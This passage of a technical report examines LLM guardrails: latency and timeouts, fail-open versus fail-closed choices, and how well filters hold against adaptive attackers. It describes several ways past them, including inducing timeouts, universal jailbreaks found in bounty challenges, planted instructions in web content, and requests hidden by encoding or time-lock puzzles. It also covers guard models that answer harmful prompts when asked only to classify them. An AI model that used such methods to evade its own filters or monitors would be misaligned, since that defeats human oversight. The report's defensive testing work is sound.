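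Smaller chunks are better for the customer in both modes, but they require more checks, and each check has less text to judge. A sentence that is harmless by itself may complete a set of dangerous instructions. The guardrail can reread the whole reply at every check, but unless it stores its earlier work, it would read 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000 for a 1,000-token reply split into five equal chunks.

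The check also has to finish before the next chunk is ready, or a backlog builds up. At 100 tokens per second and 200 tokens per chunk, the guardrail has two seconds. AdaGuard with full reasoning would need almost 12 seconds, so it would fall further behind with every chunk unless several checks ran in parallel. A guardrail that scores every token in turn has only ten milliseconds for each. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic required its output filter to preserve streaming and not delay the first token.

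The harm from unchecked text depends on who receives it. People read around four words a second, so someone watching a reply appear will have read only eight or nine words if the guardrail blocks it after two seconds. If the app then removes the text, the damage is probably small. But if a program receives the reply, or the user is recording the screen, the deployer no longer controls the tokens that have already arrived.

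### Before, during or after

A blocking check has to finish before the next step starts, so its full delay adds to the user's wait. The parallel mode described earlier can hide some or all of that delay. Suppose the model needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first words. At its p99 of 99 milliseconds, AdvGuard would add 99 milliseconds as a blocking check and nothing in parallel. AdaGuard without reasoning takes 2.6 seconds, so it would still add 2.1 seconds in parallel.

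Running a check in parallel with the model is safe only if the model can't do anything irreversible before the check finishes. Pal and colleagues conclude that Uber's guardrails must block, because the input check has to finish before the agent starts work. This makes sense for their system, which checks the user's request and the final reply but not the actions in between. An assistant that only writes text could start writing during the check. An agent could also start reading and planning, if a separate check holds each tool call until it has a verdict, as StepGuard does.

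After-the-fact checks add no delay because the user already has the reply. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI sometimes runs its internal Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about content from a written policy, this way to keep delays low. Such a check can lead to a warning, a suspended account or a better filter, but it comes too late to stop the first harmful reply, a payment or a file deletion. Checking afterward suits slow, careful judges and problems that develop over many messages.

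Some guardrails check each query quickly but are slow to recognize an attack. AdvGuard at first judges each query separately. It analyzes linked queries together only once a group reaches 30, and then again after every ten new ones. If it detects an attack, it blocks the rest of the session, but the attacker may already have received some of what they wanted. A deployer who measures only the time per query would miss this delay.

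### Setting a timeout

A check that exceeds its timeout returns no verdict, so a shorter timeout leaves more items without one. With AdvGuard's measured delays, a timeout of 99 milliseconds would leave 1% of checks without a verdict, and a timeout of 55 milliseconds would leave 5%. The deployer has to choose whether the guardrail lets those items through (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed).

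Guardrail B from the earlier example catches 85% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the deployer sets the timeout at B's p99 latency, about 10,000 requests a day get no verdict, and on average one of them is harmful.

| | Harmful requests caught per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
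| No timeouts | 85 | about 500 |
| 1% time out, fail open | about 84 | about 500 |
| 1% time out, fail closed | about 85 | about 10,500 |

On average, failing closed stops one more harmful request a day than failing open and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. Timeouts would then cause 20 times as many wrongful blocks as B's mistakes. Accuracy benchmarks would not show this, because they normally have no timeout.

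The comparison changes greatly if the timeouts aren't random. Long inputs take longer to check, and a flood of requests slows every check. An attacker who can cause timeouts can get far more than one harmful request a day past a guardrail that fails open. A deployer can reduce this risk by limiting input length and the number of requests per user, and by always sending over-long inputs to review instead of letting them pass unchecked.

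Retrying a check that timed out often helps. If 1% of checks time out independently, only one in 10,000 will time out twice in a row, although the longest possible wait doubles. During an overload, retries make the problem worse because they add requests to a server that already has too many. Limiting the total number of retries prevents a short slowdown from becoming an outage. A system can also send a second copy of the request to a different server once the first has taken longer than the p95 latency, and use whichever verdict arrives first. This adds only about 5% more checks. But if the two copies can produce different verdicts, the result will sometimes depend on which server responds first.

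### Failing open or closed

A verdict may be missing for reasons other than a timeout. The guardrail may be down, an overloaded server may reject the request, or the verdict may arrive in a form that the software can't read. During an outage every check fails, which makes the choice between failing open and failing closed much more visible.

Suppose a chatbot and its guardrail are each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. Each is then down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the guardrail fails closed, the service works only while both are up:

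0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998

If the guardrail fails closed, the service is down for about 86 minutes a month, twice as long as the chatbot alone. If the guardrail fails open, the service is down for 43 minutes, but another 43 minutes of traffic goes unchecked, which is about 30,000 requests a month at a million requests a day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about three of the unchecked requests will be harmful, or more if attackers notice the outage.

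A backup guardrail avoids most of this conflict. If it is also available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the two will be down together for less than three seconds a month.

| | Service down per month | Unchecked requests per month |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 43 minutes | about 30,000 |
| Fail closed | 86 minutes | 0 |
| Fail closed, with a backup guardrail | 43 minutes | 0 |

This calculation is correct only if the guardrails fail independently. Two guardrails in the same data center, or from the same provider, may fail together. If the main guardrail is a rented model, a simple backup on the deployer's own servers, such as a small encoder classifier with some pattern rules, is less likely to fail at the same time, though it is less accurate.

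Whether to fail open or closed depends on what the unchecked item could do. For a tool call that moves money, deletes data or sends a message, failing closed is usually better, since a delay is easier to repair than a wrongful payment. For an ordinary question to a shop's assistant, failing open for a few minutes may do less harm than turning away every customer, especially if the guarded model would refuse most harmful requests anyway. A service that helps people in a crisis has good reason to avoid both and could send those messages to a person instead, because a blocked message could be as dangerous as an unchecked one.

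A service can make different choices for different actions. During an outage, the shop's assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours but stop changing orders. It should tell customers that order changes are temporarily unavailable, because a standard refusal would wrongly suggest that they had broken a rule.

A company that rents its filter from a cloud provider may inherit the provider's choice of what happens when the filter times out. Before launch, the company should find out what that choice is and whether the response distinguishes "judged safe" from "not checked". If both arrive as an ordinary reply, the company can't tell that the filter has failed open. The surest test is to disable or slow the guardrail in a trial system and see what reaches the user. In live use, the company should count missing verdicts separately from passes and blocks, and set an alarm for when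 they rise.

### When a guard model answers instead of judging

A guard model can also respond on time without giving a verdict. Young found that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes wrote harmful content in response to prompts they were supposed to classify. Young calls this "helpful mode". It can happen because a guard model is still a language model, and its training makes a label the most likely output but doesn't rule out an ordinary answer.

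The harmful text reaches a user only if the deployer's software passes it on, which it should never do. The text may still end up in logs, where staff or other programs can read it. A more likely problem is that the software misreads the answer as a verdict. Young's software first looked for each model's expected format, then for keywords that suggested refusal or permission. A crude keyword search that looks for "safe" anywhere in the output will match an answer that explains a "safe" way to do something dangerous, and even the label "unsafe".

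A deployer can prevent unreadable verdicts by restricting the output. The serving software can set the probability of every token to zero except those that form a permitted label, or it can read each label's probability directly without generating text, much as a typed decision model does. Both methods guarantee a verdict in the right format, but the verdict may still be wrong. A guard model that would have answered the prompt instead of classifying it is not working as intended on that input, and both methods can hide this. If the software lets the model write freely, it should accept only an exact label and treat everything else as a missing verdict.

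## How well does a guardrail hold against attackers who adapt to it?

Timeouts, unstable verdicts and unreadable labels let harmful requests through by accident, but an adaptive attacker looks for openings by changing a blocked request, trying again and keeping whatever works. A fixed test set can't measure how well a guardrail withstands this, even if it contains only attacks, because the people who wrote them couldn't adjust them to this guardrail's responses.

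### An average and a maximum

Let s(x) be the probability that an attempt x succeeds. On a fixed set of n attempts, the attack success rate is an average:

fixed-set rate = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

An attacker with a budget of B attempts needs only one success and can base each attempt on the replies to earlier ones. The matching quantity is a maximum:

adaptive rate = the highest chance of at least one success that any strategy can reach within B attempts

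In their survey, Wang and colleagues score guardrails by the share of attack attempts that succeed, but they define the attacker's goal as the highest success probability over all possible prompts, with no limit on the attacker's budget.

The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a guardrail always stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks and always lets the other ten through. Its fixed-set rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten can reuse it and succeed every time. A guardrail that blocked only exact copies of the 1,000 attacks would have a fixed-set rate of zero, but an attacker could get past it by changing a single word.

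A tester can calculate the average exactly but can only put a lower bound on the maximum, because nobody can try every strategy. If a team of attackers fails, either the guardrail is strong or the team was weak, and a tester can't tell which from the success rate alone.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 published defenses, most of them in more than 90% of cases, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They criticize the common practice of testing a new defense on old attacks that worked against earlier models. Some of the 12 defenses change the guarded model's instructions or training and aren't guardrails in the sense used here. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defenses, and they warn against comparing the rates.

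OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the origin of a test set matters. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models, then tested old and new models on them without the guardrails used in production. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 10.3% of the prompts about severe biological harm, and Astra refused 98.2%. On cybersecurity prompts, Sol refused 59.0% and Astra 91.5%.

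OpenAI says low scores are expected for the older models because the prompts were built to defeat them. Astra has probably improved a great deal, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. But the test was close to adaptive for the older models and fixed for Astra, so the gap in scores overstates the improvement. A fair comparison would give attackers the same time and budget against each model.

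### What a useful test reports

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect all of the target's parameters and internal states, those who see only the scores for each possible output, and those who see only the final output. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defense works, because designs leak and a defense should still work when they do.

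Attackers can realistically have the highest level of access to many guardrails, because anyone can download Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard and practice on a private copy, where the deployer can't see or limit the attempts. A deployer can still keep its policy and thresholds secret, and it shouldn't show users the guardrail's score, but it would be unwise to depend on this secrecy.

The report should also state how much effort the attackers spent, in attempts, computing time and hours of human work. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail at all. In their view, a defense that a group of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. For a deployer, it is more practical to know how the chance of success grows with the attacker's effort. OpenAI reports one of its tests this way, counting the model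 as passing at n attempts only if it avoids giving harmful help in all n.

Hours spent by human attackers need a separate entry because automated attacks cannot yet fully replace people. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, in which people succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Two further items describe what the attacker gains. The first is how many requests the method works on. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every request in a subject, is more dangerous than a method that works on a single request. The second is how harmful the answer is. A vague or wrong answer to a dangerous question may get past the guardrail without helping anyone, so a tester needs a baseline to compare it with, such as the answer of a model without safeguards.

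### Thousands of hours against one guardrail

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented test of a guardrail against attackers who adapt. The guardrail, built at Anthropic, uses one filter to check the prompt and another to score the reply as it appears. Both filters were trained on examples that a language model wrote using a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which the researchers call a constitution.

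Anthropic received 800 applications to attack the prototype and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers described the system's design to the participants, and for most of the program each participant could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

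The researchers graded each answer against a list of key facts drawn from answers that a model without safety training gave to the same question. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points of a typical answer from that model. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match that model's level of detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

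Results varied widely by question. At the half-detail mark, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. A vendor that tested a single question could therefore get a flattering or an alarming result from the same guardrail.

The grading had weaknesses too. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the scoring, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report did seem to succeed on all ten questions, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the reply. The error was in the software around the filter, so a test of the filter alone would have missed it.

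The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so its record is only weak evidence that a usable guardrail could do as well. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to block chemical-weapons content. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

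That is a large reduction, and some of the attempts were aimed at classifiers of this type. But the rate was still measured on a fixed set of attempts. About 440 of the 10,000 worked, and an attacker who found one of them could use it as a starting point.

Anthropic next opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

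In a blog post about the earlier program, Simon Willison criticized the decision to look only for a universal jailbreak, arguing that a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this focus because someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable help with many steps and can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

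That reasoning fits weapons much better than other harms. A shop's assistant does harm as soon as it reveals one customer's address, and someone who asks for malicious code can run it and find out within minutes whether it works. Deployers facing either risk should count every successful attack.

### What zero successes can show

If none of n random attempts succeeds, the 3/n rule that applied to false positives also gives an upper limit for the true success rate. The rule comes from asking how large the success probability p could be if a run of n failures still had a 5% chance of happening:

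(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 attempts, the limit is 0.3%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that success rate still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that future attempts come from the same source as those in the test, and that each is independent of the last. A lock with a four-digit code would survive 1,000 random guesses about 90% of the time, and the 0.3% limit would be correct for further random guesses. But it would not predict the success of someone who had watched the owner open the lock. An adaptive attacker is more like that observer, because each reply reveals something about what the guardrail allows.

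For the same reason, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak don't justify an upper limit of 3/4,720 per hour. An attacker's chance of success isn't the same in the fortieth hour as in the first. In the public challenge, all four complete successes came in the last two days. Applying the same rule to the chats from the five days before would have given a very low limit on the success rate.

Counting people instead of attempts makes a little more sense. None of the 183 active participants in the private program found a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6% of participants. At 1.6%, five or six of the 339 participants in the public challenge would have found one. Only one did, or 0.3%, so the two results are consistent, though this is only a rough check because the questions and participants differed. However, a single universal jailbreak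 is enough to let other people get past the guardrail if the finder shares it.

A report that no attack succeeded is most informative when it describes the attackers, what they knew, how long they tried and how close the best of them came. Anthropic's page on its later system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that no universal jailbreak has been discovered "yet", and a failure to find one can't support a much stronger claim.

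### Fifteen attempts at GPT-6 Astra

Few recent figures on attack success state how many attempts the attacker had. One that does comes from outside testing by the security company Gray Swan, which examined whether instructions planted in web pages, files and other outside content could make an agent take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are averages over the scenarios.

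The user in these scenarios is innocent and the attack comes from somebody else's text, so this isn't a jailbreak rate. The test also isn't fully adaptive, because the 1,810 attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026 and OpenAI released Astra in September. The people who wrote the attacks had probably never tried them on Astra.

The 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts can't be converted into a rate per attempt without knowing how success varies across scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed against Astra in about 45% of scenarios. But if Astra failed every time in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the attacker would still succeed in only 8.5%. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for one attempt and for ten, which helps because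 a curve that flattens early suggests a few very weak scenarios.

The size of the improvement depends on who attacks. In OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. In Gray Swan's test, they became about three times rarer. OpenAI's figure is per attempt, while Gray Swan's covers 15 attempts. OpenAI's test also uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI trains its models to resist that kind of attack. Results from outside testers are usually a better guide for buyers.

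| | Anthropic, private program | Anthropic, public challenge | Gray Swan's test of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' knowledge | The design, and which answers had passed | The published method, and whether each answer passed | Attacks from earlier competitions |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours, 183 active people | About 3,700 hours, 339 people | 15 attempts per scenario |
| Success | One method answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | One method gets detailed answers to all eight questions | At least one attempt leads to a harmful action |
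| Result | None | One | 8.5% on average |

The last row doesn't rank the three systems, because the table compares different attackers with different goals.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks of Astra's biological and cybersecurity safeguards. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equal to one A100 running for 23 years, counting only the computing by the model under attack. OpenAI did much of its internal testing with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws), and OpenAI added protections against them.

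Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, under which a jailbreak must unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. The companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts.

Results like these may not hold for the next version. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported its two newest models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones, and that it had adjusted what they refuse in response. A deployer who uses a guardrail with someone else's model should repeat the attack tests whenever that model changes, even if the guardrail stays the same.

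### After somebody gets through

Because testing can't rule out a bypass, the deployer also needs to know how quickly it could notice one and repair the guardrail. Suppose someone publishes a working bypass and 200 people a day use it. If the deployer takes five days to notice and two more to repair the guardrail, the model gives about 1,400 harmful answers. Halving the repair time would prevent 200 of them, while noticing after one day would prevent 800.

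Failed attempts are often the earliest sign of an attack. An attacker whose attempts each have an independent 0.5% chance of success has a 5% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 99% chance within 1,000. If the service suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, the attacker needs about 100 accounts to make 1,000 tries, so the price and difficulty of opening an account become part of the defense. Suspending accounts doesn't help against someone who practices on a downloaded copy of the guardrail until they have an attack that works.

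Such a rule needs a time limit and a review, because honest users also collect flags. A customer who sends 50 harmless requests a day would reach ten flags in 20 days with guardrail A from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. With guardrail B, which wrongly flags 0.05%, the same customer would take more than a year. People who work in chemistry or computer security would reach ten flags much sooner than most.

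OpenAI uses milder measures before banning an account. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then add monitoring, refuse more kinds of request from that account, or ask the user to apply to a program for verified researchers. It acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is imprecise and may affect legitimate security work. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their own users, so that all their customers don't lose access because of one attacker.

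Bug bounties can alert a company to a bypass without relying on reports from its victims. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers and is also meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects them. Since May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons found on social media and public forums. Paying people to pass on these methods can help the company learn of jailbreaks that the original finders don't report.

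A deployer could sort its own jailbreak incidents by urgency, using a scale like the one Anthropic introduced for jailbreaks related to hacking. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal describes that scale in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). The scale takes account of how easy a method is to discover, whether someone could turn it into a tool that works without expertise, and whether it unlocks one prompt, one type of prompt or everything the user asks afterwards.

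Bounties are a cheap way to attract a lot of effort. Anthropic's private program paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. But the reward terms also limit what the company learns. Participants could earn a bounty with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks, and a criminal group may expect to gain far more than a $15,000 bounty.

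How quickly a guardrail can be repaired depends partly on its type. A deployer can add a pattern rule within minutes and change an LLM judge's written policy the same day, though the policy edit may flip unrelated verdicts. A trained classifier needs new examples and another round of training. Anthropic's approach shortens this, because the team can add a category to the constitution and have a model write the examples. A company that rents its guardrail has to wait for the vendor. In most cases, lowering the threshold is a quick stopgap, but it causes more wrongful blocks. Published repair times seem to be rare, so a buyer should ask the vendor how long its last few repairs took.

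Fixed attack sets are useful again at this stage. Before release, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks and tried systematic variations on them. The rerun shows whether old vulnerabilities have returned, and the variations show whether a fix works on more than the exact prompt that was reported. The deployer should also rerun its harmless prompts, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it, which can also block legitimate requests.

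### Is a guardrail that can be beaten worth having?

Determined attackers eventually get through, and the people a guardrail does stop may mostly be curious or careless, so one could conclude that guardrails are pointless. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and the next section covers theoretical arguments for a similar limit.

The usual reply is that a guardrail makes an attack take more time and effort. Without classifiers, 86% of Anthropic's synthetic attack attempts succeeded, so an attacker would have needed little effort to find one that worked. With classifiers, a crowd of people offered a cash prize and given instant feedback on their answers needed most of a week to find one universal method. Many people willing to spend ten minutes on a harmful request would give up before spending days on it.

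This reply depends on the deployer's ability to respond to attacks. If the first attacker publishes the method, others can reuse it with almost no effort until somebody repairs the guardrail. Anthropic made attacks easier than normal in its public challenge by deliberately leaving the classifiers unchanged and by letting participants check their answers far more easily than someone who would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Attackers always have the first of these advantages, an unchanged guardrail, in a service where nobody reads the logs.

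Some direct evidence supports layering safeguards. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of prompts from their private program through different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's own safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The output filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the other two layers. It judges the reply, so an attacker who has disguised the request still has to get a harmful answer past it. The figure in the first row is probably low because some participants changed the meaning of a question to get past the filters, and so got an answer of little use.

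These rates also come from a fixed set. Layers help less against an attacker who searches for a request that gets past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but could miss 10% if they all missed the same attacks. Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss many of the same attacks. For its biological safeguards, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap in their mistakes.

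Partial protection can also make a long task much harder to complete. Sharma and colleagues modeled a multi-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If every step requires a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers present the model as an illustration, and it assumes that steps are independent and equally hard. That assumption would fail if a universal jailbreak worked on all the steps at once, or if the attacker could use another source, such as a textbook, for the steps that the guardrail blocks.

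The objection is strongest when a single successful attack does serious, permanent damage and the attacker can tell immediately that it worked. This is true of an agent that can send any refund to any account. The owner could spend months lowering the attack success rate against the guardrail, or could cap refunds at the order price and pay them only to the original card, so that an attacker who beats the guardrail gains very little.

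## Can a guardrail be much cheaper than the model it protects?

Checking every request with a second model as large as the first would roughly double the computing bill, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues looked for a cheaper method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But a filter that does far less computation than the model it guards can't process everything the model can, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference.

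### Limits in theory

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no prompt filter can work if it runs significantly faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals, and must let through a large and varied set of innocent prompts.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, even with many processors. The classic version asks for the result of squaring a number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n:

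r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the result in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

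Other versions of the theorem apply even to filters with more computing power than the model. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the hidden requests, where polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The same holds if the model has a public key, which the filter also knows. Another theorem covers filters on replies, for cases where it is hard to determine whether a reply is harmful.

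These results mostly rest on unproven assumptions. The shared-key version needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a proof that they exist would also settle whether P equals NP. A faster algorithm for a hard problem such as 3-SAT would not refute this assumption unless it ran in polynomial time, and a complete break of one cipher would still leave other candidate one-way functions.

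The time-lock version is more exposed because it needs a particular kind of puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that a quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle. Newer puzzles rely on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy equations that cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. Learning With Errors is a lattice problem, so any new attack on lattice problems has to be checked against the exact version a puzzle uses. An attacker with a secret key as long as the message can hide a single request that no filter could detect, without relying on any assumption.

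A bigger reservation is that the model in these proofs is built to find and obey hidden requests. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Still, an ordinary model wouldn't look for a hidden request, so the attacker would have to include instructions for decoding it, and the filter could read those too.

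In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply computability theory to chat models, which can read and write programs. Rice's theorem, a classic result in that field, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs act as malware and others don't, so no filter can classify every program correctly, however much computing it uses. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

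Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose the model can encode its reply with any reversible code the user asks for, and the filter receives only the encoded reply. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one. A filter that had to treat a text and its encoded version alike would have to block everything or nothing.

Real models aren't that good at communicating in code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of disguising requests and answers on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a much worse answer, although newer models may lose less. The argument is weaker still if the filter reads the prompt along with the reply, because it can then see the request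 to use a code.

Theorems like these show that some prompt gets through, but not how many ordinary harmful requests will, and most people who send such requests don't use cryptography. Virus scanners face the same undecidability result, and companies still run them because they catch many viruses. A guardrail that uses little compute could miss every prompt of the kind in the proof and still stop 95% of the harmful requests a service receives, though the true percentage has to be measured.

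### How much computing a guardrail adds

A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. A guard model with 4 billion parameters that reads every token once would add about 1% to the computation of a 400-billion-parameter model, but 50% to that of an 8-billion-parameter model. This overhead grows if the guard rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

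The amount of computation a model needs is only a rough guide to its running cost, because a lightly used processor wastes energy. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA B300, each token took 994 millijoules with one user and 347 with sixteen. A small guard model running alone on a mostly idle GPU can therefore use nearly three times as much energy per verdict as one on a busy GPU.

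### The arithmetic of a cascade

A deployer can also save money by using the expensive check only where a cheap one finds something suspicious. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share r of requests, then

expected cost per request = c₁ + r × c₂

Suppose the first check costs 1 unit per request, the second costs 100, and the first escalates 5% of requests to the second. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per request, about a seventeenth of the cost of running the second check on every request.

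The price of this saving is that the second check never sees what the first one passes. If the first escalates a share d₁ of harmful requests and the second catches a share d₂ of the harmful requests it receives, then

overall detection = d₁ × d₂, which can't exceed d₁

If the first check flags 95% of harmful content and the second catches 97% of the harmful content flagged by the first, the cascade catches 92% overall. A perfect second check would raise this to only 95%.

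False positives multiply in the same way, which works in the deployer's favor. If the first check escalates 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, users see a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The first check can therefore be far more suspicious than a guardrail that blocks on its own. Where harm is rare, r is nearly equal to its false-positive rate. Lowering its threshold catches more harm and costs more, as in these invented figures:

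| Requests escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Cost per request | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 2 | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 6 | 92% |
| 20% | 99% | 21 | 96% |
| Second check on everything | – | 100 | 97% |

The table assumes that the second check catches 97% of the harmful requests that reach it. If the requests it misses are mostly ones the first check would also miss, the cascade detects more overall, possibly as much as 95% in the second row. Shared blind spots weaken a system in which either filter can block a request, but they don't lower detection further in a cascade, because both checks have to flag a request there anyway.

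The deployer also has to plan for bursts. If half of all requests looked suspicious during an attack, the average compute per request would rise from 6 units to 51, and the escalated requests would start to queue.

### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate prompt and reply filters of the original Constitutional Classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each part of a reply together with the prompt and so is more likely to recognize a disguised answer. It needed 50% more compute than the separate filters. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe.

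The next table compares the systems. A serious bypass is a method that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| | Computing, previous system = 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
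| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade formula accounts for the last step almost exactly. In the two-classifier version, the first stage handled all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute, while the second handled about 10% of the traffic. A probe uses almost no compute, so replacing the first stage with one would leave 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe also escalated only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the figure to 3.5.

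The formula explains only part of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier by itself used a third of the compute of the exchange classifier it replaced. The cascade therefore cut compute by a factor of slightly less than two, and the newer model and more efficient software account for the rest.

The last system decides escalated items by combining both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. This helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, a probe combined with a classifier let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did, even though the two classifiers cost more to run.

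The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the previous guardrail's compute, not of the guarded model's. Anthropic puts the overhead on the guarded model at about 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The two sources roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the guarded models differed.

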